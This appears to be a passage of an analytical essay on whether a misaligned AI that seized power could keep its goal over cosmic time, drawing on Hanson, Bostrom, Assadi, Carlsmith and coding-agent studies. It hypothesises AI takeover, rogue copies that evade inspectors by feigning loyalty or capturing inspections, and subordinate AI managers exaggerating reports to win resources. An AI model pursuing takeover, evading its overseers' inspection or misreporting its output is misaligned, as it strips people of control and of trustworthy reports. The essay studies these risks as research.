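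These tests use human experts as the standard. A ruling AI wouldn't need to share their taste, but it would need to tell a sound plan for building its successor from one that only looked sound. If it could try thousands of plans on small models and measure the results, as the agents in the ten-fault experiment did, poor judgement would mostly slow it down. Poor judgement is more dangerous when faults appear only in a successor more capable than anything the AI has tested, because the AI then has to choose a plan before it can see the results.

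## Would competition and selection replace the original goal?

A misaligned AI could preserve its goal perfectly and still lose control of the future to systems with other goals, if those systems grew faster. This would be selection, in which variants that grow or spread faster come to make up most of a population. Selection requires variation (members of the population differ), inheritance (their descendants resemble them) and growth rates that depend on the differences. AI systems that copy themselves could meet all three conditions. Error correction would make accidental variants much rarer than among animals, but rival projects and redesigned successors would still differ from one another, and any variant that did well could copy itself exactly.

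### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faction of AI systems holds a millionth of all resources and its resources grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. It would match the rest combined once its size relative to them had grown a millionfold, which would take ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.01 years, or about 1,400 years. With an advantage of 0.1 percentage points, it would take about 14,000 years.

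| Extra growth per year | Years to equal the rest, starting from a millionth | Starting from a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 points | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.01 points | 140,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.001 points | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |

A faction that starts out a million times smaller needs only twice as long. Over a billion years, an advantage too small to measure would seem to be enough for a faction to replace the original goal.

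The advantage has to last, though, and growth would eventually run into limits. If everyone else's holdings grew at 2% a year, they would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁰ in 14,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of time, whereas minds that can copy themselves could multiply exponentially. Once growth reached its limits, a faction could gain only at other people's expense, and those people would have time to react. In the 1,400-year example, the faction takes about 460 years to go from 1% of the total to half, which is long enough for the others to copy its methods or attack it.

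The advantage may also shrink as the faction succeeds. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its lead disappears. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to weaker parties forming a coalition against whoever is taking over. If AI systems behaved like this, no single goal would have to win everything. The original lock-in would still end, because an AI that was one competitor among many would no longer be in charge.

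### Futures that nobody would have chosen

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which selection eliminates things people value. In one, people have uploaded their minds to computers and can hire specialised modules to do arithmetic, handle language and eventually make their decisions. More efficient competitors gradually displace those who insist on doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. In the other scenario, minds are still conscious, but humour, love and play disappear because selection favours endless repetitive work. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things worth having.

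He also distinguishes dying out from shrinking as a share of the whole. A population could keep all its members and property while faster-growing neighbours took everything else. Similarly, a misaligned AI might keep its goal and go on making paperclips in one part of the Solar System forever, while others decided what happened everywhere else.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a case where selection is especially severe. Colonists land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. They vary in what they want, each colony decides for itself, and nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star, so the first to arrive gets it. If, at the front of the expansion, more than one seed from each colony survives on average to found a new colony, some colonists can trade part of that growth for speed, perhaps by leaving sooner, and pull ahead. Their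 descendants form the new front, where the same trade can be made again, until an average of only one seed per colony survives to settle a new star. The enormous growth at each star then only makes up for the seeds lost between stars, and anyone who diverts resources to another purpose falls behind.

Hanson says these aren't the only reasonable assumptions. Colonists that all came from one AI and reliably shared its goal wouldn't vary as the model requires.

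Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming, which produced more food on the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen the change. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he concedes that no memoirs survive from reluctant early farmers, but thinks the account is plausible enough to take the worry seriously.

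The definition depends on what people would have chosen beforehand. Assadi expects that whoever lives in such a future will probably find it reasonable, because competition will have shaped their preferences too. So an AI civilisation might not regret losing its founder's goal.

People today can keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them more competitive. He suggests that this freedom may be temporary. Technology now changes too fast for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to take over, but if invention slowed, selection would have time to work. This complicates one argument for durable lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect technological maturity to end a major source of upheaval, but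 among rivals it would also let very small advantages add up.

### Would a takeover stop the race?

Assadi lists three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong coordination among independent powers could do the same without a central ruler. In the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, for instance, licensed fishers prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot, so the fishers could police the system themselves. The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, would let a group ignore its competitors because they couldn't conquer it. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

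If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no estimates of his own. With invented values of 60%, 70% and 50%, the lower bound is 21%. He adds that people who think humanity may go extinct or lose control to AI first should scale the figure down. A 20% chance of that lowers the bound to about 17%. To get the product of the three original values below 1%, someone would need to be about 78% confident in each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed, or 99% confident in one of them. Even then, the actual probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government could exist and choose not to interfere, or it could fall apart. Assadi points out that one lasting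 a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of Earth's habitable future.

His adjustment treats an AI takeover as an alternative to an evolutionary future. That is right if one AI takes over and stays united. A completed takeover gives the AI a monopoly on force, which is what Assadi means by a world government. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with only one decision-making power at the highest level, and says an overwhelmingly powerful machine could be one. He argues that only a singleton could control evolution, because if a local power restrained competition among its members, less restrained rivals would outgrow it. Bostrom hoped a singleton could protect happiness and friendship, but by the same reasoning it could protect a misaligned AI's goal, such as making paperclips.

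If several AI systems with different goals took over together, they would have to coordinate or rely on defence. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate easily by showing each other their code and altering themselves so that they keep their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their own brains.

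He also gives an example of how hard it can be to trust shared software. A 2015 programming contest asked for a program to check whether objects were real nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. The program had to look harmless to expert judges but secretly approve fakes. The winning entry could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. AI systems might be better than the judges at spotting such tricks, but their opponents would also be better at hiding them.

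Taking over the world doesn't make defence easier than attack, because which is easier depends on technology and, if the AI systems spread out, on the physics of space.

### Copying the winner and spending the gains later

Even if competition continues, it may not change anyone's final goal. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Both need energy, factories and security first, so both can build the same factories and weapons and reinvest everything they earn. They have no reason to behave differently until they start making paperclips or staples. If both wait to do that until the competition ends, selection can't favor either goal, and each AI keeps roughly the share of resources it started with.

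An impatient AI would spend some of its returns on paperclips now instead of reinvesting them all. If full reinvestment would make its holdings grow by 5% a year, and it spends a tenth of its returns on paperclips, its holdings grow by 4.5%. A rival that starts with a millionth of its resources and reinvests everything will overtake it in about 2,800 years. Selection would therefore remove impatient AI systems, but not those willing to wait to make paperclips.

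Putting off a goal until expansion is over might barely slow the expansion. Assadi says the earliest such argument he knows of is Carl Shulman's, from 2012. Shulman compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives with one that only wants to spread. Both would send out self-replicating probes, which would need to carry a huge amount of information about navigation and manufacturing. Adding instructions to create happy lives after the expansion might increase that information by a billionth and slow the probes by a trillionth. When the second civilisation's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the first's would be a hundredth of a light year behind. At close to the speed of light, a four-day head start would make up the difference.

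The earlier growth calculation shows how weak such a disadvantage is. Suppose the pure spreaders started with a millionth of all resources and grew at 1% a year, and carrying the instructions reduced growth by a trillionth of that. The pure spreaders would need about 1,400 trillion years to catch up. The expansion of the universe, which limits how far any probe can travel, would have ended the competition long before then. These figures are guesses about machines nobody has built, but even if the disadvantage were a million times larger, catching up would still take 1.4 billion years.

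### When copying the winner fails

The strategy-stealing assumption is the idea that agents with one set of goals can always copy their competitors' methods. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, collects several ways it could fail. He distinguishes these from races that leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race between two powers that would both prefer fewer weapons. Those powers have a reason to make a deal, but deals don't help when one side wants the race for its own sake.

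Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly everything there to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted paperclips couldn't copy this without destroying the material it hoped to turn into paperclips, and it would have nothing to offer the locust in return for slowing down. How much this matters depends on whether burning so much speeds up expansion, and on whether slower settlers can defend what they have. A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defence in space proved too weak.

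Some of the other failures are much less of a problem for a misaligned AI than for people. Good agents may refuse to lie or cause suffering, even when doing so would help them win. They may also want to protect fragile human bodies, which gives their enemies an obvious target. An AI that wants paperclips needn't have either disadvantage, so it should find it easier to imitate a ruthless competitor. Its goal could still hold it back if, like the reward-counter goal, that goal made the AI's copies into rivals.

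The failure most relevant to lock-in is that some agents may not mind value drift. Carlsmith notes that these agents could save the resources others use to prevent it. They could also save time. Suppose two AI systems start with equal output, and each new generation doubles the output of the last. One checks every successor for drift and takes two years per generation, while the other skips the checks and takes one. After 20 years, the second line has doubled ten more times and produces about 1,000 times as much as the first. But after 20 unchecked handovers, its original goal may be gone. Whatever goal it has by then could determine the future, even though no one chose that goal for its content.

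This objection is serious while AI systems are improving quickly, but it weakens later. If only 20 such generations are possible, the careful AI reaches the final design after 40 years, provided its rival hasn't destroyed it by then. After that, neither line needs new designs, and an exact copy is easy to verify. How much selection would favour carelessness therefore depends on how long better designs keep appearing and how hard each one is to check. The careful AI would fall behind for as long as progress lasted if every advance in AI brought a new and equally difficult alignment problem. But if checking mostly required solving the problem once, it would face a long delay early and then compete on nearly equal terms.

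An AI that already rules without rivals can take the extra year. So for a single AI, careless or locust-like competitors are a danger mainly before its takeover is complete, or if they arise inside its own regime.

### Rogue copies and splinter factions

Even after competition between powers ends, the AI systems that one power runs can still compete with each other. Suppose a regime runs a trillion AI systems, and a fault gives one of them the sole goal of copying itself. If it and its copies double in number every month and nobody stops them, there will be about a trillion of them after 40 months.

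Suppose that inspectors find and delete some fraction of the rogues after each round of copying. Each month, the expected number of rogues doubles and then falls by that fraction. If inspectors catch 60%, ten rogues become eight on average, and the line dies out. If they catch 40%, ten become twelve on average, and a line that survives its first few months reaches a trillion in about 13 years. The regime can miss some rogues and still eliminate the line, as long as it removes them faster than they multiply.

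But inspection is also a form of selection. The rogues that inspectors miss are the ones that leave copies, so traits that make them hard to detect will spread. If one variant escapes detection 90% of the time, it could go from a single copy to a trillion in about four years, even if inspectors catch every other kind. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

Finnveden's comparison with cancer also applies here. A body's cells descend from one fertilised egg and normally cooperate. Occasionally, mutations make a cell divide when it shouldn't, and its descendants compete with the rest of the body for space and nutrients. Within a tumour, selection favours the cells that best evade the immune system. This selection can kill the body without any competition from other animals.

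In some ways, an AI regime would be better protected against rebellion than a body is against cancer. It could compare any system with a stored original, whereas a cell has no clean copy of the genome to check itself against. Natural selection also does little to prevent cancer in animals that have finished reproducing, while an AI would want to prevent rebellion indefinitely. Size needn't make the problem hopeless either. Whales have vastly more cells than mice and live much longer, but they don't get proportionally more cancer, which suggests that large bodies have evolved better defences. But a rogue AI, unlike a cancer cell, could plan. It could pretend to be loyal, recruit other systems or take over the inspections, and if it was as intelligent as its inspectors, they might never detect it.

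Bostrom suggests that advanced machines could encrypt their designs so that almost any accidental change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. He worries more about variants that arise through learning, upgrades and new combinations of existing parts. Preventing all of them might require a society that allowed no experiments and no reorganisation, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable. A misaligned AI might accept that world if it could still pursue its goal, such as making paperclips.

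The AI could also change which kinds of agent succeed. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could tax some kinds, subsidise others and ban the most dangerous. An AI that controlled every chip factory and power station could act more directly, by denying a rogue the hardware it needs to double its numbers. The 40-month calculation assumes that nothing stops a rogue from getting that hardware.

Even an AI that controls resources could undermine its goal by how it allocates them. Suppose it gives more computing power to whichever factory managers report the most paperclips. Managers that exaggerate slightly get more of it, run more copies of themselves and pass on the habit. After many rounds, most managers exaggerate. None of them has rebelled, and the AI's stored goal is unchanged, but fewer and fewer of its resources go towards that goal. To prevent this, the AI would have to count the paperclips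 itself or stop rewarding success with more copies.

A splinter faction is more dangerous than a lone rogue because it may already control territory, weapons and factories. If a large province breaks away and the AI can't retake it, the regime is no longer a singleton, and competition between powers resumes. Bostrom considers this risk for a singleton that spreads through space. He proposes giving every group of colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one that requires them to give their descendants the same desire. Checks on this would get stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection kept falling towards zero. If that chance were 1% in the first generation and halved in each later one, the total risk over any number of generations would stay below 2%. If it stayed at 1%, the regime would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 generations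 without a defection. Bostrom adds that a singleton could delay expanding until its methods were good enough, although there is no guarantee that they ever would be.

### Competition can produce a new lock-in

Competition between AI powers might end in a stable outcome, most simply if one of them wins. According to Hear This Idea's interview with Assadi, Britain went from about 1% of world output to 15% during the Industrial Revolution and acquired the largest empire in history. The United States and China each have roughly 15% now, so a similar acceleration in one of them might leave it with 95% and, in effect, a world government. An AI power that outgrew its rivals in this way would end the competition. If its goal was then stable, that goal would be as likely to last as the first AI's once was.

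A war could also end in a permanent alliance. Human allies can change sides, but Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to inspect one another and commit themselves permanently. The winning coalition could then become a singleton too, and its members could be secure forever.

Competition could also continue without producing further change. Assadi thinks that if technology stopped advancing, one set of practices might remain the most advantageous and so stay dominant indefinitely. The powers following those practices might come and go while the world stayed much the same. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how future colonists treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can explain animal behaviour by physical limits and selection because animals coordinate only locally. The same kind of explanation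 might work for unrestrained AI systems, which would fit Karnofsky's view that the long-run results of competition could be quite predictable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition than through competition alone.

Millidge is more hopeful about what competition would select for. He argues that cooperation is a powerful strategy and that affection, anger at cheats and a sense of justice help groups cooperate, so competing AI systems might develop something similar. But he lists conditions for this that AI systems might not meet, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good communication and opportunities for mutual gain. An AI that cares only about paperclips has little to trade with one that cares only about staples. Systems that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them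 might have no use for general rules against it, and systems that could merge might not need to cooperate as separate agents. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk doubts that competition would favour friendship or democracy among minds that can merge and copy themselves.

Even if AI systems learned to cooperate with one another, that cooperation might not extend to humans. Equal power is one of Millidge's conditions for cooperation because it gives each party a reason to consider the others, and humans under a misaligned AI would have almost no power. They couldn't bargain with their labour either if, as Carlsmith expects, machines eventually do nearly every job more efficiently. A struggle between AI powers might briefly make human support valuable, perhaps if people still controlled useful territory or could decide a close fight, but they would need to secure a lasting agreement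 before one side won.

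## Would a ruling system decay or meet problems its goal cannot settle?

Suppose one AI has beaten every rival and kept its goal. Hanson thinks that having no rivals could become a weakness. *Will World Government Rot?* divides systems into those that improve with time and those that decay. Animals, firms, empires, legal codes and large programs grow for a while, then become harder to change and are eventually replaced by something newer. The open systems in which they compete, such as a biosphere or a busy industry, keep improving because they can survive the loss of any one member. Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to. He is writing about human governance, but most of his examples of decay involve organisation or software, and an AI regime would consist of both. If such a regime decayed, there would be no rival to replace it.

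### How adaptation makes a system rigid

Hanson worked as a software engineer for nine years and considers software the best-understood case. He explains the process in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Engineers build a large program from modules, parts that depend on one another as little as possible, so that they can change one without changing the rest. Then new hardware arrives, or customers want a new feature, and the engineers have to make matching changes in several modules. From then on, anyone who changes one of those modules has to change the others. Each adaptation adds a few more of these dependencies and makes the next one harder, until starting again takes less work. This can happen without any random hardware faults, so error correction can't prevent it.

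Callard asked why programmers don't make changes that avoid new links. Hanson admitted he had no good answer, except that anyone who writes a lot of software sees it happen.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how changing a program could take more and more work. Suppose each alteration forces *m* further alterations on average, and each of those forces *m* more. One intended change then takes 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, or 1/(1 − *m*), alterations in total. If *m* starts at 0.5, the total is two. If every intended change adds enough links to raise *m* by 0.001, the total reaches ten after 400 changes and a hundred after 490. But if engineers remove links as fast as they add them, *m* stays at 0.5 and the total stays at two.

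Programmers call this kind of tidying refactoring. Hanson thinks it only delays the end, because it works less well each time. The best-known statement of the problem, Manny Lehman's law of increasing complexity, leaves open whether such work could prevent it. The law says that a program's complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it", as quoted in *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016). That review also describes studies in which complexity did not keep rising, and concludes that the law doesn't always apply.

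The computer scientist Daniel Lemire thinks maintenance can keep software from decaying. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), he points to Linux, which began as a way to run Unix on one type of personal computer and now runs much of the internet. By his count it had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Modules and thorough testing make this possible, as do layers of abstraction that let a programmer work on one level without thinking about the others. If updates did cumulative damage, heavily developed software should age faster than software that people rarely change, but Lemire believes the opposite is true. He grants that programmers often start from scratch, but says this is partly because writing code is more fun than reading it. Some new products also replace old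 ones because they build on better ideas, not because the old ones got worse. He sees no reason why an AI couldn't keep learning almost forever.

Hanson answered almost a year later in *Why Does Software Rot?*, which distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which isn't. He says Lemire's examples grew large because they kept their core architecture, which they could do because the problem they solved stayed much the same. When a different environment needs a different architecture, he argues, people mostly have to start over. He also thinks new systems appear far too often for young programmers' tastes to be the reason.

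Researchers have treated Linux as a prime example of Lehman's laws, according to *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024), and its developers refactor it heavily and continuously. So Linux may show that a large system can stay useful for decades if its developers keep reworking it. Whether the same would work for a million years depends on how often the regime's circumstances changed enough to need a new architecture, and a ruler with no rivals could control much of that.

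### Old firms and old states

The evidence from firms is mixed. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), a study of more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009, found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age, and that about half disappeared within a decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these exits, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. *On the Mortality of Companies* concludes instead that the broad pattern resembles human mortality. Hanson accepts the constant death rate, but claims that firms rot because other research shows that older firms grow more slowly. He adds that industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them.

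Hanson later added to his list a study of states, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries. The sample was 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Scheffer and colleagues list growing complexity as a possible cause, along with inequality, environmental damage and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense.

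After two centuries, though, the risk stopped rising, which allowed some states to last for millennia, according to the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states*. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's argument, since a state that kept becoming more rigid should also have kept becoming more fragile. One explanation is that the fragile states had already fallen by then, so those that remained were unusually resilient.

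None of these states ruled the world, so rivals may have ended many of them. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model of farming empires that comes closer to the case of a ruler without rivals. As a simulated state grew, fewer neighbours could invade it, yet all of the largest empires collapsed from within because their populations grew until there were too few elite positions. In the model in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, factions can defect from the state, and inequality is typically corrected through large upheavals that can include complete collapse. Both mechanisms depend on subjects who want something for themselves. A regime run by loyal copies of an AI would have no disappointed elites, though one whose copies each wanted their own reward might have a similar problem.

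Hanson's own examples also suggest that a system can decay without ending. He says that government agencies may perform worse and worse yet survive, because nobody competes to do their job. Armies often decay during a long peace, and nobody notices until the next war. A misaligned AI that decayed like this might waste half its steel and take a century to approve a new mine, and still easily keep unarmed humans out of power. Rigidity would even help preserve its original goal, and would endanger the regime only if something required a quick or unfamiliar response.

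### Could the regime renew itself?

A digital regime could rewrite its own software before the decay became serious. Hanson says Google basically rewrites all its software every three years. *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents monitor and improve a codebase all the time, although it lists trust in such agents among the unsolved problems.

Today's AI agents don't yet maintain their own code well. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote programs and then extended them over three to eight stages, working from their earlier code with no memory of writing it. In 77% of the runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few overcomplicated functions. Human-written programs got worse less often and by smaller amounts. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but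 didn't slow the decline.

Repeatedly asking an AI to clean up code can make the code worse. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code refactor the same code several times. The first pass achieved most of the improvement and brought the code to the highest maintainability rating. Later passes added more code and more links between modules without making it any better. Unless it knew when to stop, an AI that constantly refactored its own code could add the kind of links it was trying to remove.

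It isn't clear, however, that these agents show Hanson's kind of rot. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes. Most of the drop came from tests that the inherited code already failed, and comparatively little from code that was harder to work with. The agents had left mistakes behind, which better checking could catch. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found added difficulty after only two steps and predicts that it will compound. Subtle changes in the code's behaviour were the clearest warning sign.

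The quality of the builder also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 proposed changes to real projects and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures, the five commercial agents differed more from one another than agents did from humans. None of this is a sound basis for predicting how well a much more capable AI could maintain itself if it had centuries to do so.

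Even if rewriting works, it brings back some of the variation the regime wants to avoid, because the AI could lose its goal at each handover to a new design. The regime could keep this variation small by redesigning rarely. With the checks assumed in the earlier handover table, one complete redesign every thousand years would leave the goal a 90% chance of surviving a billion years. The regime could also restart a stored copy of the AI's original software, which would have none of the links that later adaptations added. This would solve the problem completely if the world had barely changed, but in a very different world the copy would have to adapt again and would start to accumulate links of its own.

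The regime's other option is to hold internal competitions. Hanson asks how little competition would be enough to prevent rot. His general advice is to set the rules of a contest and leave the contestants alone, as a sports league defines the game without telling teams how to train. An AI could let several factory designs compete while its goal and its judges stayed fixed. But a regime worried about disloyalty would also want to inspect how the contestants prepare. Every inspection rule has to fit with the others, so tight supervision would recreate the tangle of interdependent rules that competition was meant to clear. If supervision were loose, variants could mislead the judges, like the factory managers who exaggerate their output.

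The regime also could not let its judges and inspectors compete freely for their positions, since the winners might have a different goal. It would have to keep the top of the system from decaying in some other way, perhaps by keeping it very simple. Hanson asks whether simplicity and few dependencies might be enough to prevent decay in a world government, but leaves the question open.

### Cases the goal does not decide

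A regime that adapts also has to apply an old goal to new situations. Even if an AI has accurate data, sound reasoning and a clear picture of what exists, its goal may still not determine what it should do. In the ontological crises described earlier, by contrast, the AI's picture of the world no longer includes the things its goal refers to.

Suppose training accidentally gave an AI the goal of preserving human democracy. It seizes power to protect elections from interference, then lets ten million surviving people elect a council to run their local affairs. Later, some of them move their minds onto computers. The week before an election, one voter makes a million copies of herself.

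If every copy votes, she controls about 9% of the electorate, and anyone who could afford 11 million copies would control a majority. The AI could instead make copies share the original's single vote, and let two voters who merge into one mind keep both votes. The total number of votes would then stay the same however often people split or merge, which seems to solve the problem.

But children get votes when they grow up, and a copy who has lived her own life for 20 years and disagrees with the original about everything is a lot like a grown child. If such copies get full votes, a person who copies herself every 20 years, and whose copies do the same, will become 1,024 voters after 200 years and over a million after 400. If they don't, a copy will still be unable to vote at 300, though a newcomer can vote at 20. The phrase "human democracy" fits both arrangements, and nobody who used it in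 the AI's training data was thinking about either. The AI would also have to decide whether a mind on a computer is human.

Forethought gives "preserving democracy" as an example of a rule that a stored judge might have to interpret. The whole regime could act on the judge's answer, so disagreement over the rule's meaning needn't start a war or bring down the regime. But the answer would shape everything that followed, even though the original goal didn't determine it. If the AI met 20 independent questions like this, each with two acceptable answers, it could end up with any of about a million constitutions, all faithful to its original goal. The AI's rule would be locked in, but its later decisions would determine what kind of society it ruled.

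The rulings would also accumulate. If later judges had to respect them, each new ruling would have to fit with more earlier ones, and the regime's law would grow rigid in the way its software might. Hanson says this has happened to human law. About 150 years ago, most people could go to court without a lawyer and argue their case informally before a jury. Now judges have to instruct jurors in principles and tests that few jurors understand. A ruler can sometimes restructure and simplify the law, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. An AI could also ignore precedent and use a new judge for every case, but then the judges might give the copies a million votes in one century and a single shared vote in the next.

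### Stopping philosophy and technology

A regime could avoid hard questions by stopping people from asking them. Forethought observes that even incoherent values could last if the regime stopped people from examining them. Banning new technology would also keep many of the questions from coming up. If nobody could copy minds, the AI in the example would never have to decide how many votes a copy deserves.

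The same ban would slow rot. Hanson's example is software for calculating with matrices, which are grids of numbers. The definitions never change, so decades-old code still works. When Callard suggested stopping change as a remedy, Hanson agreed that people find it appealing and said that a world government might respond to decay by forbidding all further changes. This frightens him because a static society eventually loses to outsiders who kept improving.

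Lehman's laws describe a similar dilemma for ordinary software. According to *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), a program serves its users less and less well unless people adapt it, but adapting it makes it more complex. A regime that stopped adapting would likewise be limited to the abilities it already had. If it hadn't learned to live in space, it would end when Earth became uninhabitable.

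It would see that deadline coming, though. If it had 500 million years left and needed 1,000 years of research to leave, it could remain unchanged for all but 0.0002% of that time. Threats that nobody has predicted are harder to prepare for. Forethought notes that Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan had time to rearm, but a frozen regime that faced a new kind of attack might have to restart research it had abandoned a million years earlier, under rules designed to prevent that research.

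An AI could do that more easily than a human government. Soldiers forget their skills in peacetime, but stored copies of a research team would be as good after a million years as on the day the AI switched them off. They might still not be good enough, since the last problems they practised on would be very old. The AI could also spread its backups and build strong defences before it stopped changing. If it waited until technological maturity, it would miss no important inventions by stopping. The dilemma is hardest for a regime that stops changing early, while it is still confined to one planet and other beings could invent something it hasn't.

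An AI would give up less by stopping only philosophy. Forethought thinks that technological progress alone is unlikely to change a regime's values, though engineering may be hard to separate from philosophy. An AI might have another reason to ban philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that all institutions that pursued philosophy ambitiously might end up acting similarly, for instance if there are moral truths that careful thinkers would all discover and follow. Only regimes that avoided such philosophy would then keep their distinctive goals. A misaligned AI might not be moved by moral truths even if it found them, but if it suspected that it would be, it would have a motive to stop looking for them.

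### Would a simple goal escape the dilemma?

A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible seems to leave much less to interpret. The AI doesn't need to know who counts as a person or whether a copy may vote, but it does need to know what counts as a paperclip. Because it wants as many as possible, it will push that definition to its limit. A tonne of steel makes a million one-gram paperclips or a trillion one-microgram ones, so if the tiny ones count, the AI should make almost nothing else. A person who wanted a few boxes of paperclips would never need to settle how small one can be, but the answer changes the AI's total a millionfold.

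The AI could settle the minimum size of a paperclip once, early on, and store the answer with its goal. Few later events would reopen the question, since new forms of society have no bearing on it. Some harder questions would remain, such as whether to take a gamble that offers a small chance of vastly more paperclips. A cautious AI could fix a rule for those too, and keep it even if it was a bad rule.

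However, a simple goal makes it harder to give up technology. The AI that protects elections could achieve most of its goal on one planet with twentieth-century machines. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would forgo nearly all of them by staying on Earth, so it has to keep improving until it can use the resources of space. During that time it risks both rot and bad handovers, because the machinery that serves a simple goal can be as complicated as any other. After technological maturity, it could stop redesigning itself and lose few paperclips, and its circumstances might then be stable enough for old code to keep working.

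Surviving humans would gain little from this AI's answers to the questions it did find difficult, such as the proper size of a paperclip. By contrast, the election AI might decide that its subjects' council should control the army too, because a democracy without power hardly counts as one.

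## What would interstellar distance, alien civilisations and physics do to it?

An AI that kept its goal and its machinery in order would still face threats from outside. One is distance, which it could avoid by staying on Earth. But Earth won't last forever, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would leave early to find more material. Nothing travels faster than light, so a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A colony at one edge of the galaxy would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from the other.

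### Colonies that must act alone

Forethought would prefer to have one central judge decide unclear cases, but distant colonies couldn't refer cases to it. They would have to interpret the goal for themselves, and their interpretations might diverge. A regime that only wanted to survive could keep communication delays to a few years by settling only a few neighbouring stars, but a regime that wanted the whole galaxy couldn't limit itself in this way.

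Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that every expedition can carry the same goal, protected by the same error correction. Each colony would have its own archive and its own copy of the original judge, so it could interpret the goal without consulting Earth. Colonies might develop different procedures while apart, but when they met again they could settle their differences with an algorithm they had all stored before leaving.

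This works best when colonies face the same questions with the same evidence. Exact copies of a judge that receive the same information in the same order will give the same ruling, however far apart they are. But colonies around different stars will learn different things. If two colonies independently settled the election AI's 20 open questions, with each answer equally likely, they would have about a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on all of them.

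The regime could reduce this problem by settling every question it could think of before anyone left. For questions that came up later, colonies could make provisional rulings, send each other their evidence and run the judge again on all of it. Even colonies on opposite edges of the galaxy could complete 5,000 such exchanges in a billion years. But some provisional rulings, such as a decision to give every copied mind a vote, would be hard to reverse by the time the judge ran again.

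An agreed procedure also helps only colonies that still share the goal, because a colony whose goal has changed has no reason to follow the procedure unless the others can force it to. Suppose the AI settles 100 billion stars and each colony has a one-in-a-billion chance (an invented figure) of losing the goal. About 100 colonies would then lose it. They would hold only a billionth of the stars, and selection among colonists would affect whether that share grew.

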